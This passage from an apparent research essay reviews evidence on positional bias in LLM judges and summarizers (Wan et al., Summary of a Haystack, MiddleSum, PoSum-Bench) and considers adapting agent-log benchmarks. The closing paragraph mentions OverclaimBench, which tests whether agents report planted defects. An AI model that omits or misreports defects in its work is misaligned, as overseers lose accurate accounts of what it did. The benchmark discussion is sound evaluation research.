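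*On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* provides evidence for this. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether summaries were faithful to all their source documents at once, then compared its verdicts with human labels. They repeated this with the documents most similar to the summary placed first, in the middle or last. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries, where guessing gives 50 percent:

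| Source | Original order | Relevant first | Relevant in middle | Relevant last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv papers | 57.6 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 57.0 |
| Chemistry papers | 63.4 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 59.7 |
| PubMed papers | 80.1 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.5 |
| MultiNews | 52.2 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| DiverseSumm | 57.4 | 55.0 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

The summaries and human labels were the same in every column. On MultiNews, where the original order was arbitrary, moving the relevant articles to the front changed accuracy by 7.8 points, though some of this could be noise because there were only 90 summaries. Accuracy was lowest with the relevant documents in the middle on the ArXiv and chemistry papers, but not on PubMed or DiverseSumm. This is weak support for the researchers' conclusion that the judge itself has trouble with documents in the middle of its input.

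They therefore recommend scoring each sentence against one document at a time, as they did in their own position measurements. This makes document order irrelevant and lowers average accuracy only slightly, from 64.1 percent when the judge reads everything to 63.3 percent. Both figures are low enough that someone would still need to check the judge's scores by hand.

To check a log summary, the judge could receive the summary's sentence about the copy and the original entry from step 140. If the total of 9,870 appeared only at step 20, the judge would also need the entry from step 20. A claim that nobody compared the row counts is harder to check because no single entry can confirm it, so a program has to search all the later steps.

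### Benchmarks that already do part of this

*Summary of a Haystack* comes closest to the registry design. It contains 92 tasks built from ten sets of about 100 artificial conversations or news articles, with an average of 93,000 tokens per set. The researchers know which documents contain each fact because they planted the facts. The prompt also sets the number of bullet points, so a model can't improve its coverage by adding bullets, though it can still do so by writing longer ones.

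The test by Laban and colleagues is easier than finding one inconspicuous error because each fact appears in at least five documents and the prompt names the subject to summarize. The researchers also tested position by placing all the relevant documents first, last or in random order. All three models they tested had their lowest joint score for coverage and citations in random order. The researchers interpret this as being "lost in the middle", but no condition grouped the relevant documents in the middle. Grouping them at the start or end may have helped simply because it kept related facts together.

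*MiddleSum*, from Ravaut and colleagues, has 225 examples drawn from five existing datasets of scientific papers, government reports, television transcripts and news. The examples average about 11,300 tokens, which makes them far shorter than a long agent log.

*PoSum-Bench*, from Sun and colleagues, needs no registry or human summary. For each of 2,773 conversations, it uses embeddings to find the sentences that a summary seems to have skipped. If these are mostly late in the conversation, the summary counts as biased toward the start, and vice versa. The researchers tested the measure on artificial summaries made only from the beginning, middle or end of a conversation.

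In those tests, the measure performed poorly on long texts. When a summary consisted entirely of the first 15 percent of a long conversation, the measure labeled it as biased toward the start only 65 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. One reason may be that the longest skipped sentence can decide the result almost by itself. The formula multiplies a skipped sentence's weight by about 2.7 for each extra word, so a sentence five words longer than another gets about 148 times its weight.

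The measured strength of the bias also falls as conversations get longer, even when the bias is fixed. For the artificial summaries made from the first 15 percent, it dropped from 1.48 on short English conversations to 0.14 on long ones. For the language models' summaries, it dropped from between 1.34 and 1.62 to 0.03. Sun and colleagues warn against reading the models' lower scores as better balance, because the models may just cover less of a long conversation. Part of the drop comes from the measure itself, since the artificial summaries' scores fell too, although the models' scores fell further.

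For agent logs, *LongRCA Bench* and *Who&When Pro* test whether a model can identify a labeled error when asked, and OverclaimBench tests whether an agent reports planted defects. None of the three puts the same event at different positions in otherwise identical logs and scores the resulting summaries. *Who&When Pro* would be a practical starting point for such a test because its errors have known locations, but anyone adapting it would first have to restore any reasoning missing after the injected errors.
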